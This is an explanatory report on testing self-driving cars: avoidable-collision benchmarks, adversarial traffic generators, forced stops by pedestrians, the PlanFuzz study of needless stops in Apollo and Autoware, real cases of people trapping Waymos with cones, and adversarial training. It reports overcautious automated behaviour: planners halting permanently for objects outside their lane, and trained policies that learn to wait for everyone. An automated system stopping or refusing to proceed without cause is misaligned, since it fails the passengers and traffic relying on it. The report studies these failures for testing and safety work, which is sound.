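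A slightly lower approach speed could have changed the outcome. Constant braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, in this case 17² − 6², which is just under 16². A car that braked equally hard over the same distance from just under 16 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the child. This margin is rough because Waymo's speeds are approximate. Neither this calculation nor a comparison with a human driver who also starts at 17 mph can settle whether 17 mph was too fast for that street.

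Starting the assessment too early causes the opposite problem, because every collision is avoidable if the reference driver may stop at the previous corner or never set out. The fair approach is to judge the car's earlier driving only by what it could observe at the time, such as a parked van blocking the view or children on the pavement.

To do this, a developer can let the reference driver drive the whole approach instead of taking over at the car's speed. If this driver passes parked vans at 30 km/h, the woman 12 metres ahead survives, and a collision at 40 km/h counts against the car. However, a slower driver also arrives later, so if the woman walks at the recorded times, she may already have crossed, and the reference driver avoids her by luck. The simulator should start her walk when the car is 12 metres away, whatever its speed.

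With other vehicles, the danger often develops in full view, and the developer has to define when it becomes recognisable. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) time the danger from when a vehicle cutting in has moved half a metre sideways, or when a vehicle ahead is braking harder than 2 m/s². Either condition must last 0.4 seconds, to rule out brief jitter. The tested car carries on as before until 0.6 seconds after the condition began, which is 0.2 seconds after that minimum has passed.

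### Collisions that braking would have prevented

Xiao and colleagues built CARS to produce collisions that count against the tested car. At every step, it scores the surrounding vehicles by how threatening their position and movement are, and gives control of the most threatening one to an adversarial policy. In between 12 and 16 per cent of runs, control switches to a different vehicle. They first trained the policy on recorded traffic, then trained it with PPO, rewarding it for approaching and hitting the tested car.

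The published reward has no term for avoidability, so the high share of avoidable collisions probably comes from the adversary's gentle, steady approach, which gives a careful driver time to respond. The adversary's strongest acceleration or braking in a run averaged 2.3 m/s², compared with 6.1 m/s² for STRIVE.

Their main reference driver is the Fuzzy Safety Model from UN Regulation 157. It calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. P measures whether the car could still stop if the other vehicle braked hard, and K measures whether a collision is imminent at the current speeds and accelerations. The model then brakes at

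b = 4 · P, if K = 0
b = 4 + 2 · K, if K > 0

in m/s², so it brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. Braking begins after 0.75 seconds and takes about another half second to reach full strength.

Xiao and colleagues checked the results with two other reference drivers, one a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver and the other based on Mobileye's RSS rules. They also ran the adversary, without retraining, on recordings from Chinese highways and a German roundabout. The table shows the share of collisions that each reference driver would have avoided.

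| Traffic | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets in Boston and Singapore | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Highways in four Chinese cities | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| A roundabout in Germany | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

On the city streets, all three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8 per cent of the collisions, and none of them would have avoided another 2.2 per cent. Whether the remaining 24 per cent count against the car depends on which reference driver the developer chooses.

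The lower share at the roundabout is not evidence that the tested car drove better there, because the reference drivers follow the car's original path and can only brake, which helps less when vehicles converge from the side. The Fuzzy Safety Model can respond only to vehicles that are fully ahead of the car, slower than it and moving towards its path, so it may not react to one alongside. Of the collisions the model avoided, 15.8 per cent at the roundabout required near-emergency braking, compared with 7.2 per cent on city streets.

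Xiao and colleagues therefore describe 88.7 per cent as a lower bound. If braking alone prevents a collision, then some manoeuvre prevents it, but a collision that braking can't prevent might still be avoidable by steering. The logic is sound as long as the reference driver stays within its limits, but their replay may break them. It calculates the reference driver's speed as

v_ref(t) = max(0, v_car(t) − Δv(t))

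where Δv is the total speed removed by the reference driver's braking so far. The tested car's own braking is already in v_car. If the car was braking at 4 m/s² and the model adds 6 m/s², the replay slows at 10 m/s², far harder than the model is supposed to brake. Some collisions could then look avoidable when they were not. How much this matters depends on how often the tested car braked before impact.

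The replay starts from the car's own speed, so it also largely does not penalize a car for approaching a blocked view too fast. This matters less in a test with only vehicles, but Xiao and colleagues note that pedestrians and cyclists will need their own movement limits and rules for responsibility.

The adversary did not depend much on the driving program it had trained against. When Xiao and colleagues replaced that program with two others, the Fuzzy Safety Model still avoided 87.8 and 86.0 per cent of the collisions. Their comparison with other search methods is less reliable, because the 44.8 per cent for SafeSim, the strongest of those methods, represents only 13 avoidable collisions out of about 29.

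### Learned planners that failed to brake

Before testing any driving program, Zeng and colleagues design the scenario so that failure is avoidable. A language model turns a description, such as a vehicle ahead braking hard, into a formula in signal temporal logic. Each clause specifies the one road user whose movements it may change. The software first finds a path for the attacker, assuming the car carries on as before, and then finds a response for the car.

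Without this separation, the software can move the attacker out of the way to satisfy the clause that keeps the car safe. When Zeng and colleagues let every clause move both vehicles, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71 per cent to 1 per cent.

With the separation in place, 284 of 400 attempts produced valid scenarios. The car's planned response was calculated with knowledge of what the attacker would do next, which no real driver has. Zeng and colleagues therefore tried a simpler response, in which the car carries on until the reaction time has passed and then brakes in its lane. This response avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios and never required braking harder than 2.0 m/s², half the rate that UN Regulation 157 treats as comfortable.

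They then tested two published driving programs based on neural networks, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, and a simple reactive planner for comparison. The scenes came from nuScenes and from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenes for testing planners. A run counted as a failure if the planner was at fault in a collision or drove off the road. The table compares each set of 100 scenarios with the same scenes before the software added the attack.

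| Planner | Scenes | Failures with the attack | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | nuScenes | 6% | 0% |
| Flow Planner | nuScenes | 17% | 2% |
| Diffusion Planner | CommonRoad | 13% | 3% |
| Flow Planner | CommonRoad | 18% | 4% |
| Reactive planner | CommonRoad | 8% | 1% |

Almost all the learned planners' extra failures were at-fault collisions with the attacker. A simple response would have prevented them, so they are much better evidence of a flaw in the planner than a raw collision count. If anything, the count is lenient, because it includes only collisions that were both avoidable and the planner's fault. It leaves out avoidable collisions that were the attacker's fault under the rule, which a developer would still want to know about.

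Avoidable scenarios still vary in difficulty. Zeng and colleagues changed theirs so that the vehicle ahead braked to a standstill and the car had to respond more strongly. In the nuScenes braking scenarios, the median braking needed rose from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s². Flow Planner's failure rate on the same cases rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and Diffusion Planner's from 8 to 11 per cent. A failure rate on avoidable scenarios is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how much braking the scenarios required.

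The results are also weak evidence about pedestrians, because only 11 of the nuScenes scenarios in the planner test involved a pedestrian or cyclist crossing. Diffusion Planner failed 20 percentage points more often on these than on the unedited scenes, but with so few cases the plausible range is from 2 points less often to 57 points more often.

### From 40 to 80 per cent avoidable

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to search for collisions in the CARLA simulator. A small "student" model writes speeds and positions for two vehicles around the tested car, and a more capable "teacher" gives it advice when progress stalls. The tested car used CARLA's built-in autopilot on a map with wide, highway-style roads. More than 90 per cent of about 9,000 scenarios ended in a collision.

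The avoidable share was 39.8 per cent when the car aimed for 60 mph and 80.3 per cent when it aimed for 48 mph. Ghazal and colleagues call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or if the clear distance ahead exceeded

d_stop = v² / 2a + 1.5 metres, with a = 6.5 m/s²

Reducing speed by 20 per cent shortens the required braking distance by 36 per cent, from about 57 metres at 60 mph to 37 metres at 48 mph, so many more collisions pass the test.

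But the speed does not affect every search equally. With PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that Ghazal and colleagues used for comparison, 31 per cent of the collisions were avoidable at both speeds. They suggest that some of its runs place a vehicle right beside the car, and a stopping distance 20 metres shorter would help little there. The avoidable share also varies with the driving program. When a learned program called TransFuser replaced the autopilot at the 60 mph setting, 84 per cent of the collisions were avoidable.

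Results differed widely between runs with the same speed, search and driving program. At 60 mph, the standard deviation across ten runs was 18 percentage points. Ghazal and colleagues report an average of 60 per cent across the two autopilot set-ups, but this average does not represent the results of either one.

Their rule also makes it easy for a collision to count as avoidable. It allows no reaction time, and it can use a moment before anyone could have recognised the danger. If a vehicle swerves in just ahead half a second before impact, the rule can count the collision as avoidable because the lane was clear a second earlier. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds themselves, and regard the result only as weak evidence of a fault that developers could correct.

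The example of the woman 12 metres ahead shows how much the choice of reference driver alone matters. The table gives each driver's stopping distance.

| Reference driver | From 40 km/h | From 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s reaction, 7 m/s² | 14.4 m: unavoidable | 9.1 m: avoidable |
| UN Regulation 157 values: 0.75 s, 6 m/s² | 18.6 m: unavoidable | 12.04 m: just unavoidable |
| Ghazal and colleagues: no reaction time, 6.5 m/s², 1.5 m margin | 11.0 m: avoidable | 6.8 m: avoidable |
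| A fast machine: 0.1 s, 7 m/s² | 9.9 m: avoidable | 5.8 m: avoidable |

The regulation's model was not designed for pedestrians, and its braking builds up gradually, which would add about 2 metres to the stopping distance at 30 km/h. Developers who report an avoidable share should therefore state the reaction time, when it starts, and the braking rate.

### Whether a human should set the standard

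The last row of the table suggests an objection to using a human driver as the benchmark. A machine that can react in 0.1 seconds can stop from 40 km/h within 12 metres, but a human reference driver with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds cannot. A developer using that reference would therefore excuse the machine for hitting her, and the benchmark would leave out failures that a machine should be able to prevent.

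Hostile people make this problem worse. If they deliberately step out 12 metres in front of robotaxis more often than in front of human drivers, excused collisions could become common for robotaxis while staying rare for human drivers.

The test records only whether a collision happened, so a car that hits the woman at 40 km/h without braking gets the same result as the reference driver, who hits her at 21 km/h. Comparing impact speeds, as Waymo did in Santa Monica, would be an easy way to recover some of the lost information.

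A model of a human driver may also fail to match how humans drive. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published model on 3,279 recorded lane changes. Even after training on each lane change, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7 per cent of cases. Engineers had intended this model to help a car's controller predict other drivers, so the result does not discredit the regulation's reference driver. But anyone who uses a model to claim that a human would have crashed too should show that the model behaves like a human in that kind of situation.

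The reply to the objection is that no car can pass without some benchmark, because a lorry can hit even a parked car from behind. A developer who counts every collision can't tell when the software is good enough.

This reply justifies having a benchmark, but not necessarily a human one. To find faults, developers can use a machine reference with the shortest reaction time that current sensors and computers allow. They should not use the tested car's own reaction time, because slower software would then face an easier test. They can use the human reference separately to check that the car at least matches a careful driver. When the woman steps out 12 metres ahead of a car at 40 km/h, the machine reference would avoid her but the human reference would hit her at 21 km/h. A car that hits her at that speed or less has done no worse than a careful human, but its developer still has a fault to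 fix.

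## Behaviour that stops the car without a crash

A car that never moves would get a perfect score on a count of avoidable collisions. If a pedestrian steps into the lane 25 metres ahead of a moving car and stays there, the car stops with room to spare and waits. Waiting is the right decision at every moment, but the car makes no progress until the pedestrian moves.

A *forced stop* is a failure in which other people make the car halt or stay halted without a crash. Security researchers call it *semantic denial of service*, by analogy with attacks that make a website unusable by flooding it with requests. Forcing a stop takes much less skill than Acero's simulated attacks, which usually failed when there were small errors. Someone who wants to hold a robotaxi in place only needs to know that it won't drive into them.

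### The crossing game

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, both crash. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse a similar contest between a pedestrian and a self-driving car at a crosswalk. The article appeared online in October 2016, when its argument first attracted attention. The Register (2016) explained that pedestrians hold back in front of human drivers because they know the driver may run them over. It said pedestrians will either know that automated cars give way or find out by meeting them.

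A made-up example shows how the incentive works. Suppose that crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian, that being hit costs her 100,000, and that waiting is worth 0. If p is the chance that the driver fails to stop, stepping out is worth on average

(1 − p) · 1 − p · 100,000

If p is 1 in 10,000, this comes to about −9, so she does better to wait. If p is 1 in 1,000,000, it comes to about 0.9, so she does better to cross. The break-even point is about 1 in 100,000. She stays on the kerb because the occasional driver is drunk, distracted or reckless, and a car that reliably stops removes that danger and therefore her reason to wait.

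More people would not necessarily be hit. With a failure rate 100 times lower, pedestrians would have to step out more than 100 times as often before collisions became more common. The main cost is delay. Suppose a car needs T = 4 clear seconds to get past a crossing and people step out at random, λ of them per second. Its average wait for a gap is

(e^(λT) − 1) / λ − T

If one person steps out every 10 seconds, the car waits about 1 second. The wait rises to about 9 seconds with one person every 2 seconds, and to about 50 with one every second. A modest change in how readily people step out could therefore change the wait a lot on a busy street but hardly at all on a quiet one.

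Millard-Ball saw both advantages and drawbacks in this. According to his university, UC Santa Cruz, he expected that pedestrians could act with impunity and that cities might shift towards neighbourhoods designed around walking, but that slow progress in urban traffic might put people off self-driving cars. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050.

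Manufacturers have a strong reason to keep p low. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, an article in Maclean's, notes that Volvo and Google had volunteered to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, and argues that this would force them to design cars that avoid all contact with pedestrians and cyclists.

The argument also assumes that people can tell which cars are self-driving, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. If they can't, their risk depends on the average failure rate of all the cars on the road. With the two rates above, about 91 per cent of cars would have to be self-driving before stepping out was worth the risk. But a Waymo robotaxi is easy to recognise by its roof sensors, so pedestrians can treat it differently even where it is rare. Even then, only people who leave it enough room to stop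 can rely on it to do so.

### Whether people take advantage

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* observes that on a busy street in Rome, residents cross calmly while tourists hesitate and then dash, because residents know how local drivers behave. If crossing depends on experience in this way, people will probably behave differently around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

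Some early reports fit this prediction. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) cites accounts from Waymo, Volvo and Uber of human drivers "bullying" their self-driving cars. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of the cars' cautious driving. Volvo's response was to leave its first self-driving cars unmarked, according to a 2016 headline in *The Guardian*. These accounts come from the companies and mostly concern drivers, who risk a dented car rather than their lives, so they are only indirect evidence about pedestrians.

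Pedestrians have not caused gridlock by exploiting the caution of self-driving cars. Waymo's annual trips tripled to 15 million in 2025, according to Erin Griffith of *The New York Times*, which would be hard to explain if pedestrians were regularly stopping its cars. However, robotaxis are still a small share of traffic, and Waymo has also changed how its cars drive. SFist, a San Francisco news site, describes the software as somewhat more aggressive and human-like than at first, though still very cautious near crosswalks when pedestrians are about. The lack of gridlock could mean that people don't exploit cautious cars, or that the cars have become less cautious.

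News reports cannot settle this either, because nobody reports a pedestrian who crosses a little early. A fair test would compare how often people step out in front of recognisable robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossing, with similar gaps and speeds, and repeat the count as residents gain experience with the robotaxis.

### Stops for things that were not in the way

Wan and colleagues built a fuzzing tool, PlanFuzz, to test planning software for needless stops, such as stopping for a cardboard box on the verge. Their first problem was that a program can't detect a needless stop as easily as a crash, because the car may have a good reason to stop, such as a woman standing in its lane.

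They solved it with *planning invariants*. An invariant names a driving situation, sets conditions for the surrounding objects, and states what the car must do if every object meets its condition. For a car following its lane, the rule is:

every object meets its condition → the car does not stop

A stop is unjustified if the planner stops the car when every stationary object, vehicle and pedestrian in the scene meets certain conditions. A stationary object must lie completely outside the lanes the car plans to use. A vehicle must be following the car, or driving elsewhere with no sign of moving into those lanes. A pedestrian must be off the road, either standing still or walking without heading for the car's path. Wan and colleagues based these conditions on ordinary driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. Similar invariants cover cars that give up a necessary lane change or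 fail to enter a clear junction.

PlanFuzz adds objects to scenes recorded in a simulator and moves any object that breaks a condition to the nearest place that satisfies it. It then runs the planner and measures how close the code came to deciding to stop. For example, if the planner treats a lane as blocked when the free width falls below the width of the car, PlanFuzz tracks the difference between the two widths and keeps the scenes that reduce it. The planner receives the true position and size of every object, so perception errors cannot cause the failures. The tool needs the planner's source code, so only people with access to that code, such as its developers, can use it.

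Wan and colleagues tested the planners in Autoware.AI 1.14.0 and in versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo, the open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu. They found nine faults, seven of them in Apollo. Those seven affected both versions, and the researchers confirmed that they were also in 6.0, then the latest version.

| Planner | Situation | What triggered the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
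| Apollo | Following a lane | Stationary object | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lane | Another vehicle outside the target lane | Lane change abandoned, destination never reached |
| Apollo | Passing a blockage in the oncoming lane | Vehicle or object in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a blockage in the oncoming lane | Object off the road | Permanent stop |
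| Apollo | Junction with traffic lights | Pedestrian standing still | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Junction with traffic lights | Pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Junction with a stop sign | Parked bicycle off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Stationary object outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicle moving outside the lane | Emergency stop |

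The lane-following fault in Apollo 5.0 came from a sensible precaution. The program kept 0.4 metres between the car and any stationary object, even one outside the lane. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, objects just beyond both edges could reduce the usable width to 1.9 metres. This was less than the 2.11 metres the program used as the car's width, so it treated an empty lane as blocked.

Autoware's margin was three times as large. In a simulation with objects beside the road, the car stopped about 10 metres before them and had not moved half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also recorded a similar scene with a real Lincoln MKZ, which a person drove for safety, so the planner never controlled the car. Autoware's planner returned a decision to stop for every frame of the recording, which confirms that the fault does not depend on simulated sensor data.

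Wan and colleagues checked each fault by hand and report no false positives. That result depends on accepting their norms, and the norm for pedestrians is the most debatable. A person at the kerb may be about to cross, as the woman by the van was, so a careful driver might well slow down, but waiting there indefinitely is much harder to defend.

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a fault, compared with 208 seconds without its measure of closeness and 165 seconds without the step that keeps objects in allowed places. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the nine faults in 24 hours. But every trial began from a scene in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, so these times are a poor guide to how long a developer would need to search new software.

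One of the nine faults was probably a simple programming error. The rest came from cautious settings or rules, and relaxing them might make collisions more likely. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed. Halving Apollo's margin to 0.2 metres would leave 2.3 metres in the narrow lane, enough for the car to pass at walking pace.

All three planners followed hand-written rules, and Wan and colleagues regarded learned planners as experimental at the time. Their results therefore do not measure how often a current learned policy would stop needlessly. Learned policies can still be tested against the invariants, which refer only to the street and the car's behaviour. A developer can run a scene with and without an irrelevant object and flag any policy that stops only when the object is there. Lim and Soh's robot, which froze because a person loitered on the far side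 of a road, would fail this test. In self-play training, such a failure ends in a timeout rather than a crash.

PlanFuzz excludes obstacles straight ahead of the car because stopping for them is correct. Most of the incidents that have troubled robotaxi passengers involve such obstacles.

### Six minutes in San Francisco

In January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding through San Francisco at night in a Waymo with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of the car, turned back and screamed at them. Griffith reports that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Waymo's cars do not move while a person is close by, and passengers cannot take the wheel.

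The passengers called the emergency services and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not manually direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him. He moved away from the car, and it drove off. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supports Fulop's account.

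Waymo called the attack a "rare occurrence" and said its support staff had stayed on the phone throughout. Fulop stopped using the service for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless Waymo changed its policy.

Locked doors do not always keep people out. Waymo's advice to Fulop worked because he faced one man with bare hands. In January 2025, a crowd in Los Angeles surrounded an empty Waymo that had reportedly stopped at a red light. The crowd shattered the windows and tore off a front door, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles' Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say* (2025). The police had made no arrests when the article appeared.

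Other passengers have felt safer without a driver. Anders Sorman-Nilsson told Griffith that five men on e-bikes stopped his Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They left after about five minutes. He thought a human driver might have panicked and made matters worse, and he found it reassuring that the car's cameras were recording the men. In September 2024, a group in San Francisco sprayed graffiti on three Waymos in about an hour and a half. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024) describes a passenger in one of them who seemed unfazed.

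### Cones and eggs in Denver

Waymo opened its service in Denver in September 2026, and within weeks one man was repeatedly trapping its cars. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) covered the case on 25 November, a day after *The Denver Post* published details from a police report. The man would stop his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, set out traffic cones and throw eggs at the car. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* quotes the police report as saying he placed the cones "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". Sometimes he drove away and left the cones in place, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*.

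The sensors correctly detect a cone on the road, and the car's software treats the area the cone marks as closed. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, gives this explanation but later describes the cones as blocking the cameras. The police account fits the first explanation better. Other people have interfered with the sensors themselves. Prosecutors say that in July 2025 a man in San Francisco climbed onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone over its sensors.

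The Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, and Lyft competes with Waymo. Wan and colleagues had named competition between companies as a possible motive for forced stops. However, the Denver man's identity and motive were unknown, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Lyft was involved.

Waymo reported seven of about 30 egging incidents to the police and asked for criminal charges. A deputy district attorney declined, calling it a civil matter. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," a spokesman said. Waymo disagreed, because it had taken the cars out of service for cleaning, which cost about $2,000. The district attorney's office then began collecting evidence of possible damage and said it would work with the City Attorney to find a legal way to stop the man egging the cars. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis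 For Months* (Stumpf) reports that, as of 3 December, officials had brought no charges and were still deciding whether he had committed a crime.

In San Francisco the damage was clearer. In July 2024 prosecutors charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism, each involving more than $400 of damage (CBS News, *Man charged with vandalizing 17 Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco's Tenderloin*). The cars' cameras had recorded every incident. The man accused of putting a cone over the sensors faced four vandalism counts in August 2025 (San Francisco District Attorney, *Man charged in connection with multiple vandalism incidents of Waymo vehicles*, 2025). One count was for allegedly stamping in the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside (CBS News, *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*). In both cities prosecutors based their decisions on damage to the car, and the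 charges did not include holding it in place.

### Who bears the risk of each remedy

The crossing game can be extended to somebody who wants to hold the car in place. The blocker's expected gain is roughly

V − p · H − c · F

V is the value to the blocker of holding the car, p is the chance that the car hits them, and H is the harm to them if it does. The last term is the chance of a penalty, c, times its size, F. More assertive driving raises p, and law enforcement raises c · F. Remote help or a way to leave slowly would reduce V, because the car would not stay trapped for long.

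**More assertive driving** moves the risk onto pedestrians. In the earlier example, waiting would be the better choice for the pedestrian only if the car failed to stop more than once in 100,000 times. An angry man who values blocking the car more than saving a few seconds would take a larger risk. No developer could defend a car that occasionally hits people to deter others. It would also endanger people who make no such calculation, such as a child chasing a ball or somebody who hasn't noticed the car. Assertiveness towards other drivers is easier to justify. A car that edges forward when its turn comes at a stop sign can still brake, and a misjudgement would probably only damage the vehicles.

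**Remote help** leaves passengers at risk while they wait. A person watching the camera images can probably tell an attacker from a confused pedestrian better than the software can, but this is little use if the operator can't act on it. Fulop reached Waymo's staff, but the car still didn't move. Remote help can also fail when nobody is interfering with the car. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck beside cones that were not blocking its way. It called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and a roadside team had to come out. The trip took over ten minutes longer than it should have.

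Letting a stopped car drive away slowly would shift some of the risk from the passengers to the attacker and anyone standing close by. SFist raises the question of whether a car should try to get away from an attacker even if it might hit him or a pedestrian. The answer depends heavily on where people are standing. At 1 metre per second, a car that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 23 centimetres, so it can move through a clear space and stop if somebody steps in. But an attacker can walk alongside a car moving that slowly. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² instead, a man running at 3 m/s keeps up with it for 3 seconds and 9 metres, close enough to fall under a wheel. If he stands in front of the car and somebody else stands behind it, the car has no clear path in either direction.

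Driving over a traffic cone hurts nobody, but the car cannot determine from the cone alone whether it is a prank or marks an open trench. A remote operator who watched someone put it there can tell which it is.

**Law enforcement** puts no one at risk from the car, but it acts after the event. Passengers are in danger until the police arrive, and the company pays for cleaning and lost trips. Cameras make it easier to prove what happened, yet the man in Denver had repeated his trick about 30 times on camera without being charged. As long as prosecutors need damage to bring a case, c · F is close to zero for anyone who only stands in the way.

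Waymo's refusal to move the car seems right when somebody is in its path, but too strict when an attacker is at the side window and the road ahead is clear. In that case a remote operator could authorise the car to drive away very slowly, still braking for anyone who steps in front. The attacker would face a small risk that he could avoid by stepping back, and the passengers would no longer depend on bystanders to distract him.

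## Training the driving policy against hostile road users

A developer who finds a way to make the car crash or freeze can retrain the driving policy on it. *Adversarial training* does this systematically. An adversary looks for behaviour that defeats the current policy, the policy learns to cope with it, and the adversary searches again. The method can also produce a car that waits whenever somebody might be hostile, which would make the car even easier for hostile road users to stop in the street.

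### Two learners with opposite goals

Researchers write the aim as a *min-max objective*:

max over θ of [ min over ψ in Ψ of J(θ, ψ) ]

J(θ, ψ) = E [ r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + … ]

Here θ are the weights of the driving policy and ψ those of the adversary. Ψ is everything the developer allows the adversary to do, such as all movements within the self-preservation limit. J is the car's average total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. The inner minimization finds the adversary that minimizes J for a given policy, and the outer maximization finds the policy with the highest such minimum.

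*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses this objective for a training method called ADV-0. Developers usually can't solve both parts at once, partly because ordinary simulators don't provide gradients showing how a small change in one vehicle's path affects the final score. Instead, they freeze the car's driving policy and train the adversary, then freeze the adversary and train the driving policy, and repeat.

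If this loop reached a point where neither side could improve, no adversary in Ψ could push the car below its current score. The proof that ADV-0 gets there assumes that each side always finds its exact best reply, which neural networks in practice do not. The same paper derives a lower limit on the car's score in real traffic:

J_real ≥ J_adv − V_max · √D · γ√2 / (1 − γ)

V_max is the highest value the car can expect from any situation, and D measures how far the adversary's traffic departs from a model of recorded traffic. With γ = 0.99, the value DriveRL uses, the last factor is 140. The subtracted term then exceeds V_max once D is above about 0.00005, and an adversary whose traffic is that close to the model would hardly be hostile. The formula therefore guarantees very little in practice, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

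### When waiting becomes the best answer

Suppose the car wants to turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle whose driver might suddenly accelerate. Completing the turn earns 10 points, a crash costs 1,000, and waiting for a later gap earns 8. If p is the chance of a crash, turning now is the better choice only if

(1 − p) · 10 − p · 1,000 > 8

which means that p must be below 2/1,010, or about 0.2 per cent.

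An adversary that causes a crash in half the turns it contests would make waiting the better choice even if it appeared in only 1 run in 200, because the chance of a crash would then be 0.25 per cent. Min-max training puts it in every run. The car could restrict its caution to hostile drivers if it recognised them early, but a driver who means to accelerate at the last moment looks like any other until then, so the policy learns to wait for everyone.

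Always waiting is a bad policy in ordinary traffic. If the real chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000, turning is worth 9.99 points, so a car that always waits earns about 2 points less at every junction. Changing the rewards does not solve the problem. If waiting earned 5 points instead of 8, the threshold would rise to 0.5 per cent, still far below the crash rate that an unrestricted adversary can cause.

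Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *From Attacks to Curricula* with attacks that cause a crash however the car responds. The car receives the same large penalty whatever it does, so the policy cannot learn from the reward which action was better. Training may collapse, or the policy may become far too cautious, probably because only a much earlier decision, such as not entering the junction, would have changed the result.

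Developers therefore usually limit what the hostile road user can do, mix in ordinary traffic, or penalise the policy for driving worse when nobody is hostile, rather than train against the worst opponent they can build.

### A defence that lasted until the next opponent

Gleave and colleagues tried the simplest version of this defence on the humanoid runner that fell over when its opponent lay on the ground. They trained the runner further against that one adversary, and the adversary's share of wins fell from 87 per cent to about 10. But the runner lost its ability to play against a normal opponent.

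They then trained another copy of the runner against both the adversary and a normal opponent, picking one at random for each game. This copy resisted the adversary equally well and lost less of its skill against the normal opponent, which still won 57 per cent of games, up from just under half. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on features of its opponent's movement that helped in normal games but were easy to manipulate.

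Finally, they froze each retrained runner and trained a new adversary against it. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had and also beat the original runner. A developer who had tested the retrained runner only against the old adversary would have thought the problem was solved.

The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, but the new ones lay down and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues infer from this that retraining had removed the runner's confusion, so that only physical interference still worked. They propose training against a growing pool of varied opponents. For a car, forcing attackers to interfere physically would be progress, because they would have to risk their own vehicles or bodies.

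Work on the board game Go suggests that more rounds of attack and retraining are not enough. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences for KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player. One was to repeat these rounds. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended version. Most of the reliable attacks were variants of one that captures a large ring of the program's stones. Retraining had taught KataGo to handle particular examples without removing the weakness behind them.

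### Attacks the car can survive

Much of the recent work on driving starts from CAT, or closed-loop adversarial training, a method from 2023. CAT takes a recorded traffic scene and changes the path of one vehicle near the car. A network trained to forecast traffic proposes a set of possible paths, and CAT picks the one with the highest value of

P(path | recorded past) · P(car's reply | path) · P(collision | path and reply)

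The first term favours paths that a real driver might take. The second predicts how the current driving policy would respond, so the attacks change as the policy learns. The product does not account for whether the car has a way out, and a path that is natural for the other driver can still leave the car with no escape.

Mei and colleagues added a check for whether each attack was solvable. They had a rule-based expert drive the car through it, and counted the attack as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and completed at least 85 per cent of its route. Then they trained the forecasting network to prefer solvable paths over unsolvable ones. Unsolvable attacks fell from 606 (about 4 per cent of the total) to 20 (0.1 per cent). The attacks stayed dangerous, with the average closest approach still about 0.58 seconds from a collision.

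They also changed which scenes the policy trained on. A second network predicted the chance that the current policy would succeed in each scene, and the training program chose scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. Without the check on solvability, this rule would be harmful because it would keep choosing scenes in which nobody could succeed.

The tests used 98 scenes from Waymo's recordings that the policy had not met in training, both as recorded and with an attack added.

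| Training scenes | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, with attacks | Route completed, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| CAT's attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
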